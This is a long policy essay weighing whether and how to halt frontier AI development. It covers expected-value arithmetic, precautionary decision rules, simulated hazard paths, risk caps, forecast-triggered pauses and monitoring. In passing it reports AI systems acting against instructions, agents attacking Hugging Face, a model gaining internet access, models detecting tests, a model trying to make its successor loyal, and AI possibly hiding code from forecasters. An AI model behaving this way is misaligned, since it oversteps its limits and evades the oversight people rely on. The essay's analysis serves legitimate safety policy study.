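In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic on how much of its work AI now does, arguing that companies can hand tasks to AI without progress speeding up. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet their output has grown only moderately. He expects people to keep the work that is too vague to specify as a task, and thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control. A fully automated research loop could remove that bottleneck, and he calls it a "much more important and tractable target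 for regulation" than thresholds of harm.

Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that delegating work to AI leaves the pace of progress unchanged. This evidence is not decisive, because METR measured well-specified tasks, which are the ones Narayanan expects AI to take over.

A LessWrong essay, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. The criticism is fair, because electricity and the internet are a reference class too. If no reference class fits AI well enough to show that it is dangerous, electricity and the internet can't show that people will have time to adapt.

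### What averaging does with a wide spread

Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

Expected value uses this average, nearly all of which comes from the less likely figure. The danger therefore remains when the two estimates disagree, and the disagreement can raise the risk one should act on, as in Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed safety arguments. Someone who was certain of the 0.1% figure, then came to doubt it this much, would have to put the risk at about twenty times what they had assumed.

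In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues against relying on averages here, because "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. These figures describe the world we probably live in, but they don't settle whether to take a gamble. People insure their houses even though most houses never burn down. In the example, the true risk is 0.1% nine times out of ten, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to large values, is 0.17%. A government acting on either number would leave out most of the expected deaths.

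Narayanan and Kapoor point out that averaging can't correct a bias that all the forecasters share. But people who suspect such a bias can adjust for it. If they thought AI researchers exaggerated the danger tenfold, they would reduce the mean in Grace's survey from about 16% to about 1.6%, still far more than a year's background risk.

A deeper problem is that the weights are also guesses. Someone who made up the 20% could just as easily have made up the 10%. The alien example shows that we shouldn't give a number weight merely because somebody proposed it. The 20% figure does have some support, since companies are trying to build such systems and existing ones have already acted against instructions. This evidence can't establish a precise weight, but it may be enough for a decision, depending on how precise the weight has to be.

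### A halt when the risk is either 0.1% or 20%

Let q be the chance that the 20% figure is right. A ten-year halt would cost 1% in background risk and halve AI risk, whichever figure is correct. The average AI risk is

r = 0.1% + 19.9% × q.

Launching now gives a survival chance of 1 − r, while halting first gives 0.99 × (1 − r/2). The halt is better if

r > 0.01 / 0.505, or about 1.98%,

which means that q must be above about 9.5%. At even odds, launching now gives a 90% chance of survival and halting gives 94%.

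So if only survival matters, anyone who rejects the halt has to be at least 90% confident in the low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection makes that confidence hard to justify, because if the forecasts are as unreliable as they believe, the low ones are unreliable too.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to the other inputs. Each row of the table changes one of them and holds the rest fixed.

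| Change to the example | Chance the 20% figure must have for the halt to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| The halt cuts AI risk by a quarter | 19% |
| The halt cuts AI risk by a tenth | 46% |
| The halt doesn't cut AI risk at all | Never pays |
| Lost benefits count as 0.1 points of extinction risk per year | 19% |
| Lost benefits count as 0.5 points per year | 59% |
| Lost benefits count as 0.75 points per year | 84% |
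| Lost benefits count as 1 point per year | Never pays |

If the halt brings no safety progress, it gives a survival chance of 0.99 × (1 − r), which is lower than the 1 − r chance without a halt for every r below 1. Even if the risk were known to be 20%, the halt would have to cut it by at least 4% of its starting level to improve the chance of survival.

The rows on lost benefits use the exchange rates discussed earlier. At 0.75 points a year, roughly the rate for someone who counts only existing people, a supporter of the halt needs to be quite sure of the high figure. Above about 0.9 points a year, the halt would never be worthwhile in this example.

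A calculation like this is useful mainly because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, but they agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Their estimates concern AI's abilities rather than catastrophe, but people who disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe could also agree on what to do, provided their estimates are on the same side of the break-even point.

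### Continuing needs the same numbers

The level rule compares AI risk with another existential risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI risk unknowable. A defender of the rule therefore can't treat the uncertainty as a reason to continue AI development by default, as people sometimes do.

Estimates of background risk are not much better founded than estimates of AI risk, since most of Ord's figure comes from human-made or unidentified dangers. As with AI, there are no comparable past cases from which to estimate the chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction.

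The conclusion of the example depends heavily on the background risk, which is uncertain. If that risk were 0.1% over ten years instead of 1%, the halt would be worthwhile as long as the 20% figure had more than about a 0.5% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 29% if the background risk is 3%, and to 91% if it is 10%. Anyone who argues that waiting is too dangerous therefore has to defend a fairly high background risk, with evidence no better than the evidence on AI.

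Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid most of this because they don't accept the level rule. They would regulate AI the way governments regulate other technologies, by responding to observable harms. Their approach still depends on an unquantified belief that no early mistake will be fatal.

### Waiting to find out

Uncertainty about the danger is a reason to halt AI development, because a government can lift a halt but nobody can reverse an extinction. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, even if it looks worthwhile on current evidence, because people may learn something in the meantime that changes the decision.

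A high risk estimate that is too unlikely to justify a ten-year halt can still justify a one-year study. Suppose, in the worked example, that such a study could establish which figure is right, and that safety made no progress during that year. The study would add a year's background risk, 0.1%. Afterwards people would launch if the launch risk was 0.1% and start the ten-year halt if it was 20%. If the 20% figure has between about a 1% and a 90% chance of being right, the study gives a better chance of survival than either launching or halting now.

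Most of this advantage disappears if the study is poor. If it detected only half of the dangerous cases, even without raising any false alarms, the range would narrow to about 2% to 15%. Above 15%, people should begin the long halt immediately, because a good result would not reassure them enough to justify continuing. A study that every system would pass has no value, however long it lasts. This matters for AI because some models can detect when they are being tested.

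A halt also closes off some options. People who die of old age during it don't get another chance, and a country that stops may lose a lead it can't recover. A halt can also cut off information, because developers learn about AI partly by building it. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The following month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supports the point about learning but is some evidence against taking reassurance from the earlier lack of harm.

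Governments can also keep their options open without halting development. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that recommends the United States prepare for several possible futures, because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. Its proposals include ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements. These resemble the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since they would have fairly minor drawbacks if the danger is small and would be essential to a halt if it is large.

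### Rules that do without probabilities

If nobody can say how likely the 20% figure is to be correct, a government might prefer a decision rule that doesn't require that probability. The table gives the survival chance for each choice under each estimate. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the better choice would have achieved.

| Choice | If AI risk is 0.1% | If AI risk is 20% | Worst result | Largest regret |
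|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 99.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 9.1 points |
| Halt for ten years | 98.95% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.95 points |

A worst-case rule, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad, leads to the halt, and so does a rule that minimises the largest regret. With two options and two estimates, a government that adopts the regret rule is in effect maximising expected value as if the estimates were equally likely, because the two methods always lead to the same choice. The worst-case rule gives no weight to the low estimate, and would lead to the halt even if the high one had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

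If a halt brings no safety progress, it gives a lower chance of survival than continuing under both estimates, so it isn't justified under either rule or any other sensible one.

The worst-case rule is also a less natural fit for this decision than it seems. Humanity might die out whether or not AI development halts, so both options have the same worst outcome. The rule favours a halt only if we compare the chances of survival under different estimates, and those chances still depend on forecasters' numbers.

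In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts worst-case reasoning only under four conditions. He adapts three from John Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

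Gardiner's principle applies only when probabilities are missing, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are. The stronger their argument, the stronger the case for precaution, provided that the danger is realistic and people can do without the extra gains. If only survival counts, people give up very little by waiting, since launching early improves their chances by less than one percentage point at best. A 75-year-old who hopes that AI will cure heart disease gives up a great deal, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to that person. Critics would also deny that the danger is realistic, which returns the dispute to the evidence.

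The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can rule out every option, because doing nothing usually carries dangers too. A halt to AI development leaves people exposed to wars, pandemics and untreated disease, and it might give a reckless rival time to catch up. Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but even that requires comparing the catastrophes possible under each option.

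Adding one possibility to the worked example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that a halt might collapse after ten years and be followed by a rushed launch that is twice as dangerous. If the original risk was 20%, the chance of survival after such a collapse would be 59%. The worst-case and regret rules now both favor launching immediately. Their results reversed because someone thought of another bad scenario, regardless of how likely it is. An expected-value calculation includes that probability. If people knew that the original risk was 20%, the halt would remain the better choice as long as the chance of such a collapse was below about 31%.

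### A speed limit with a guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use worst-case reasoning in a more limited way. In their model, a regulator oversees a company expanding a technology that is either good or harmful. Both learn which it is as the technology grows and as time passes. Growth can't be reversed. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it would keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

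Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap the technology's size for each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in, leaving the company free to do as it likes below the cap. They prove that this policy gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the company might know and whichever of these tastes for gambling it has.

Using only its own information, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it presumably has a reason, such as bad news or an expectation of learning more soon. A reason strong enough to restrain a risk-taking company would also persuade a more cautious society, so the company's private knowledge can only improve the result. Some other policies offer the same guarantee, but this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.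 Companies therefore have less reason to expect that they can pressure it into relaxing the cap.

The guarantee doesn't cover uncertainty about the danger itself. The regulator and the company begin with a shared probability that the technology is good, and the right cap depends on that probability. A regulator who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in full would have no way to set the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where it should be. Their result does show that the regulator needn't know what the company knows, or how reckless it is. Gan similarly requires a promise to hold at every rate of progress in safety research that the regulator can't rule out.

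Their model can also include safety work that makes a harmful technology good over time. They assume this work is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is large. If so, waiting while it is small lets people learn more about the danger and gives them a better chance of removing it.

### When a tiny risk could halt anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. If extinction would destroy an astronomical number of future lives, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

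Philosophers call a similar puzzle Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 version by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises to repay them by magic. However unlikely the owner thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. If the argument for halting AI had this form, anyone could justify stopping any project by inventing a terrible enough outcome.

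The survival calculation doesn't have this form, because AI and the background risk during the halt threaten the same future. Making extinction a trillion times worse therefore leaves the break-even point at 9.5%. If the 20% figure had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the average risk would be barely above 0.1%, and people should launch.

The charge does apply when people weigh a possible extinction only against ordinary losses. Suppose somebody sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new telescope will end the world. If the future could contain 10²³ lives, cancelling the telescope would save a hundred billion of them in expectation. Hardly anyone would cancel it, and one good reason is that nobody knows whether it would raise or lower the risk of extinction overall, since it might just as easily detect an asteroid in time. It is the same mistake to claim that a one-in-a-quadrillion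 cut in extinction risk justifies a year's delay without counting that year's background risk, which at 0.1% is a trillion times larger.

Worst-case rules are vulnerable too, because they apply however unlikely the worst case is. Gardiner therefore requires the outcomes to be realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the warning to a 1% risk of catastrophe, which would support drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake. But people buy insurance and evacuate towns over less likely dangers. The 1% may still be wrong, but that is an objection to the evidence rather than to how expected value treats small probabilities.

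### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom and the case for them rests on high estimates of the risk. For the same reason, they treat the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger as outside the scope of their essay. The 2023 open letter put the burden on developers, who were to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The greater a system's possible effects, the more confidence they would need.

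A burden of proof is in effect a threshold, so the worked example can show how much each burden lowers the chance of survival when it leads to the wrong decision. Suppose the government will halt only if the 20% figure is more likely right than wrong, and its actual chance of being right is 40%. The government launches, and survival is about three percentage points less likely than with a halt. Suppose instead that developers must show that the 20% figure has less than a 1% chance of being right, and its actual chance is 5%. They can't, so the government halts, and survival is less than half a percentage point less likely than with a launch. If only survival counts, putting the burden on developers is safer.

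The balance changes if a year of lost benefits is as bad as 0.75 points of extinction risk. An unnecessary halt would then be as bad as more than eight points, and asking its supporters for strong evidence would make sense. So people who disagree about the burden of proof may be weighing the two mistakes differently.

They also start from different views of what is normal. Derek Thompson, a journalist, thinks the most urgent disputes over AI policy are about this difference. If AI is like electricity, building it is an ordinary freedom, people can correct mistakes, and a ban is the unusual act that needs defending. If AI might take control from people, launching it is the unusual act, because it exposes everyone to a danger most of them never agreed to. The principle that a state must justify its restrictions to reasonable people doesn't settle which view is right, since reasonable people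 could equally reject being put at risk.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the burden used to lie with people who said AI would be able to do some task, and has since moved to those who say it won't. That seems right about abilities after the past year. It doesn't carry over to danger, because a system that can do everything a person can do might still do what people ask.

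Even people who fear AI disagree about which side bears the burden of proof. Amodei would continue unless he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he would go ahead while still in doubt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's opposite view, which is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei appears to believe that the right choices within one country could make the danger very small, whereas Lifland expects this to take many years and the cooperation of rivals.

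The two sides are closer on fully autonomous self-improvement. OpenAI has said that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", and Narayanan welcomed the statement. This position puts the burden of proof on the developer, and neither OpenAI nor Narayanan gave a probability of catastrophe to justify it. They relied on whether humans still understand the research and can oversee it, which people can observe more directly.

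## Whether developers could stop at the threshold

A rule that lets AI development continue up to a certain level of danger works only if someone notices in time that AI has reached that level and developers then stop. The danger could rise within weeks while assessments take months, and a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

### How fast the danger could rise

Gan simulates the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outclasses top experts at virtually everything. The inputs are the group's illustrative judgements, including its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results show only what those judgements imply.

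At full speed, developers use half their computing power to build more capable systems, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months, and by the end AI systems make research ten times as fast. Capability therefore rises slowly for a year and then rapidly, with the second half of the increase coming in the last three months.

At full speed, half of the danger is state risk from systems in use, and half is transition risk from advancing to stronger ones. A month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard of both kinds by 8.3%.

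Gan's regulator sets a ceiling of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The table follows from Gan's equations. In the last column, developers stop for a year at the date shown, move their research computing power to safety research, and then resume the original path a year late.

| Months since AI automated coding | Hazard per month at full speed | Chance that catastrophe has already happened | Total risk if a one-year pause starts now |
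|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.010 | 4% | 19% |
| 12 | 0.035 | 15% | 31% |
| 13.1 (ceiling crossed) | 0.049 | 18% | 36% |
| 15.1 | 0.11 | 29% | 51% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 52% | 81% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 75% | – |

Three quarters of the danger comes after month 15. If the final rate lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.

Stopping exactly at the ceiling cuts the total risk from 75% to 36%, but an earlier pause would cut it much further. Pausing after about month 16.7 is worse than continuing, because a dangerous system stays in use for an extra year and little of the later danger is left for safety research to reduce. Withdrawing the system during the pause would avoid most of this problem. With the system withdrawn, a pause at month 17 would leave a total risk of 55% instead of 81%.

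Regulators could realistically find out late that AI has crossed the threshold. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July came out nearly four months later. With the same delay, a regulator would not act on AI crossing Gan's ceiling until about month 17.

The level rule would have stopped development before the simulation begins, because the opening hazard of 0.0047 a month is about 5.5% a year, roughly 60 times Ord's background risk.

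### Why early safety work does better

Gan also examines a policy that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment. For the first year, developers put all their computing power into safety research. That power quadruples during the year, so when development resumes, they can follow the original path with one eighth of it instead of half. They put the rest into safety.

This policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and 8% even if it is only 0.69 times as productive. On the full-speed path, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Safety knowledge helps most when it comes early, because it protects people from every later system and the systems in use during the wait are not yet very dangerous.

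Under this plan, customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. A version with 7.5 months of pure safety work, which keeps serving customers afterwards, would reduce that five-year value by 4.1% and leave a risk of about 8% at the assumed productivity.

But if safety research is too unproductive, no policy can keep the danger under the ceiling without missing a deadline. Gan allows 12 months of delay, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies halted. Development can then take at most 30 months. With no safety research behind it, the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, about 57 times the ceiling. If *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption, the shortest time in which developers could learn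 enough is

ln(57) / (0.236 × *a*) months,

where 0.236 is the fastest possible monthly learning rate, with all computing power devoted to safety. At the assumed productivity this comes to about 17 months. It exceeds 30 months if *a* is below 0.57, and then the regulator has to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for development. Gan's early-safety policy works at 0.69 and above, and it is not known whether any policy works between the two figures. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a regulator who slowed development to enforce the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, about twice what the deadline allows.

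If the full-speed danger were 25% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, safety research would need only about 0.35 times the assumed productivity. Holding the final system to a stricter ceiling, Ord's background risk, would take about 1.5 times the assumed productivity. In this scenario, developers could not meet both the level rule and a one-year deadline unless safety research went better than expected.

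The AI Futures Project would prefer to save most of the slowdown for late in development, when more capable systems can do more of the safety work. Bostrom advises pausing after reaching AGI for a similar reason. In Gan's model, waiting lowers risk noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive as systems improve and early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9, which is still well before the danger reaches the ceiling. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

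Slowing down without learning anything can increase the risk, because people spend longer living with each dangerous system. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a permanent limit on the share of computing power used for capability research raises the risk by about five percentage points.

### A monthly cap on each company

The AI Futures Project proposes capping existential risk at 1% per company per month. The government would require companies to give several independent assessors the same access as employees. The regulator would average the assessors' risk estimates, using the same weights for every company.

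The group's guess of a 40% total risk under regulation corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or an average of 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, that average would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total risk at 40%. The AI Futures Project expects less danger in the early months, so it would set the limit for any single month above the average.

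The cap needs an end date, as the level rule's yearly limit does. An industry that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. The policies Gan simulates do much better because they stay well below the ceiling for most of that time. A fixed budget for the whole period would limit the total risk directly.

An advantage of the cap is that companies could meet it without slowing down. They might agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much computing power, or withdraw a model they caught trying to make its successor loyal to it. A limit on computing power gives them no incentive to do either.

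The AI Futures Project admits serious weaknesses in the scheme. It requires competent assessors, and METR's existing risk report on AI companies gives no numerical probabilities. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could use the scores to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a simple quota on computing power. The cap would also give companies little reason to fund safety research that helps only in the long run.

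The event that assessors are supposed to forecast is hard to define. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but by then the government might have lost the power to respond. If a chief executive could not switch off the company's own data centre, that would be an earlier sign, but people might not agree that it amounted to an AI takeover.

The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin no later than around the time AI fully automates coding. It warns against simply planning to wait until then, because the government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had fully automated coding.

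### Forecasts as triggers

One way to get earlier warning is to act on predictions. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a public agency run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current plans went ahead.

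If the estimates rose too high, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast danger of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Setting this rule before any pause began would address part of the fear that a halt would never end.

In Gan's scenario, a perfect forecast of the average danger over the next three months would exceed the ceiling less than two months before the current danger did. A six-month forecast would exceed it three to four months before. Starting the year-long pause when the six-month forecast exceeded the ceiling would leave a total risk of about 24%, compared with 36% if the pause began when the current danger reached the ceiling.

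Real forecasts would be worse. Abaluck finds that the best language models now seem to forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but they remain less accurate than proven superforecasters. Inside information might close the gap. The agency could test this on frequent events, such as release dates and the results of unreleased models. Success would be encouraging, but it couldn't show that the same models estimate the chance of extinction correctly.

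Developers would also have a reason to hide information, and so might their AI systems. Abaluck suggests criminal penalties for deliberate concealment, and using a mix of forecasting models from different makers without telling the companies which ones. He doubts that anyone could entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code. This is a serious limitation, because a system that could hide its work would lower the forecast just when the trigger mattered most.

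Abaluck does not set a threshold, but regards action as clearly necessary if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%. If three companies were each at the AI Futures Project's monthly risk cap, their combined risk would be about 30% a year, though that figure also includes takeovers that leave people alive. A forecast of what happens if development continues is enough for the level rule or a risk ceiling. The waiting rule also requires a forecast of the danger after a delay, because it depends on how much a pause would help.

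### When each developer counts only its own share

Developers can each stay below a threshold while the industry goes far above it. A company may defend a new system by citing its marginal risk, the danger it adds when rivals are building similar systems. If ten companies each add a 1% risk in the same month, the combined risk is nearly 10%.

The risks that developers add individually can sum to much less than the risk they create together. Suppose that each of three developers has a 50% chance of building a superintelligence, and that whichever gets there first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 17.5%. If one developer dropped out, it would be 15%, so each can truthfully say it adds only 2.5 percentage points. The three contributions sum to only 7.5 points because most of the risk from each developer would remain if it alone withdrew, since another could build a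 superintelligence instead.

The level rule has to apply to the whole industry for the same reason. If the background risk is 0.09% a year, three equally dangerous companies could each add 0.03%. If each company counted its rivals' systems as part of the background, all three would satisfy the rule however dangerous they became, because each would add less risk than the other two and the original background combined.

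A good defence of marginal reasoning is that a careful developer may displace a worse one. Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends heavily on who builds AI and how, particularly when many companies can build it. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) adds that precautions are expensive, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. He expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, although he says his views are independent.

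Suppose a careful company would launch with a 10% risk and its rival with a 20% risk. If the careful company has a 60% chance of launching first, it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 14% by staying in the race. But competition may make both companies hurry, and the benefit disappears if hurrying multiplies both risks by more than about 1.43.

The defence also depends on the company being right that it is the careful one. Several companies can each believe this about themselves, and outsiders have little evidence for judging which of them is right. In AISI's comparison of eight models after the July incidents, an Anthropic model attempted the attack most often, while later Anthropic models almost never did. A company could also stop on the condition that others follow, so continuing in the race and leaving it are not the only options.

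### What companies did in 2026

Several companies stopped parts of their work in 2026, but none did so because a risk estimate had crossed a published limit. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask for an immediate halt.

Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The mechanics of stopping therefore seem manageable for a single company. But OpenAI stopped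 in September after noticing an event, and a rule based on a gradual rise in danger might not provide such an obvious moment to act.

As a precaution, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training began. He calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

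The AI Futures Project's forecasters, in a response written by Lifland, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both descriptions can be true, because six weeks may use up a large part of one company's lead but barely slow the field while other companies keep working. What Anthropic does with the time is probably more valuable than the extra time everyone else gets. On Ord's figures, the background risk over three days is less than 0.001%, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify the delay under the waiting rule.

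### Whether rivals would catch up

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, supports a global pause but opposes the demand that companies stop even if their rivals don't. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on safety-minded people doing good work inside the companies that keep going. If those people all leave, they may slightly improve the chance of a pause but greatly worsen the outcome without one.

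Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that it is important to prepare for that. He disputes that stopping or resigning necessarily hurts those preparations, and thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies with a more limited proposal. A leading company would stop its capability research, move the staff who do it to safety and product work, and resume if others didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. If nobody followed, the company would lose part of its lead but keep its staff and whatever they had learned.

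The weak point is deciding when the attempt has failed. Irving acknowledges that a company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A fixed end date would make the decision easier, but rivals could then wait out the pause.

A country that stopped alone could also lose its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China the most dangerous systems almost immediately. These arguments support an American pause of months, but a delay of many years would still require an international agreement.

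Decker also objects that AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. Even if that is right, it isn't a strong argument against pausing now. In Gan's simulation, an early pause works so well because existing systems are still fairly safe to live with while researchers learn.

### Whether development would restart

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a halt would last much longer than anyone intended. Recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, which in turn depends on investors' confidence. If a pause broke that confidence, only the slower improvement of computer chips would remain, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter".

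That could happen, but if chips kept improving, the winter would be a long delay rather than a permanent stop. If it added 20 years to a planned halt, the extra background risk would be about 1.8% on Ord's figures. For someone who counts only people alive today, those 20 years would be as bad as about 15 percentage points of extinction risk, at the earlier rate of 0.75 points a year. Lost momentum is therefore a strong objection for people who hope AI will save their own lives, but a fairly weak one for people who care mainly about humanity's survival.

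Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if AI development halted, humanity would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will presumably still want it. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again.

The more dangerous it is to continue, the higher the acceptable chance that a halt becomes permanent. Suppose a ten-year halt adds 1% in background risk and halves the launch risk, and that never restarting would mean eventual extinction from some other cause. If launching now carries a 20% risk, the halt is better as long as the chance of never restarting is below about 10%. If the launch risk is 5%, that chance has to be below about 1.6%. Grace's confidence seems sufficient in the first case, but the second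 leaves much less room for error.

Grace also argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. The argument is convincing if the danger is high and only survival matters, but less so if the danger is small or the lost benefits matter a lot.

Developers would have more computing power after a halt, and Gan finds that this can sometimes lower the risk. In the simulation, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing, because developers then pass through the most dangerous stages faster and spend less time with each system. After about month 13, such a pause raises the risk. The result assumes that doubling the speed of an advance only doubles its monthly hazard. If haste makes each advance more dangerous overall, the extra computing power could cancel the gain.

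### How much monitoring a halt would need

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports "building the brakes" so that people can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The most advanced systems need large numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers, which governments can monitor. Better algorithms are much harder to control, because researchers can develop them without a conspicuous data centre.

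Monitoring would have to become more intrusive the longer a halt lasted. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, about a thousandth of the original amount would be enough after ten years. A regulator who began by inspecting a few huge data centres would eventually have to watch much smaller ones, or supervise researchers.

The AI Futures Project notes that devices for checking how a data centre uses its computing power might also expose its customers' private information. Technical safeguards could reduce this problem, and AI auditors could help because operators can erase an AI's memory after an inspection. Inspectors inside a few companies might be enough for a short domestic halt, but an international agreement would need hardware that governments can't easily tamper with and a way to find undeclared chips.

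Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint would concentrate power over AI or let authoritarian governments gain ground. Forbidding further progress is easier than letting it resume once it is safe enough, because resuming requires somebody to test new systems and decide who may build them. Countries may struggle to do that together without sharing their most valuable algorithms. Governments could agree to halt first and settle those questions later, but if people began to evade the halt, they might have to settle them in a hurry.
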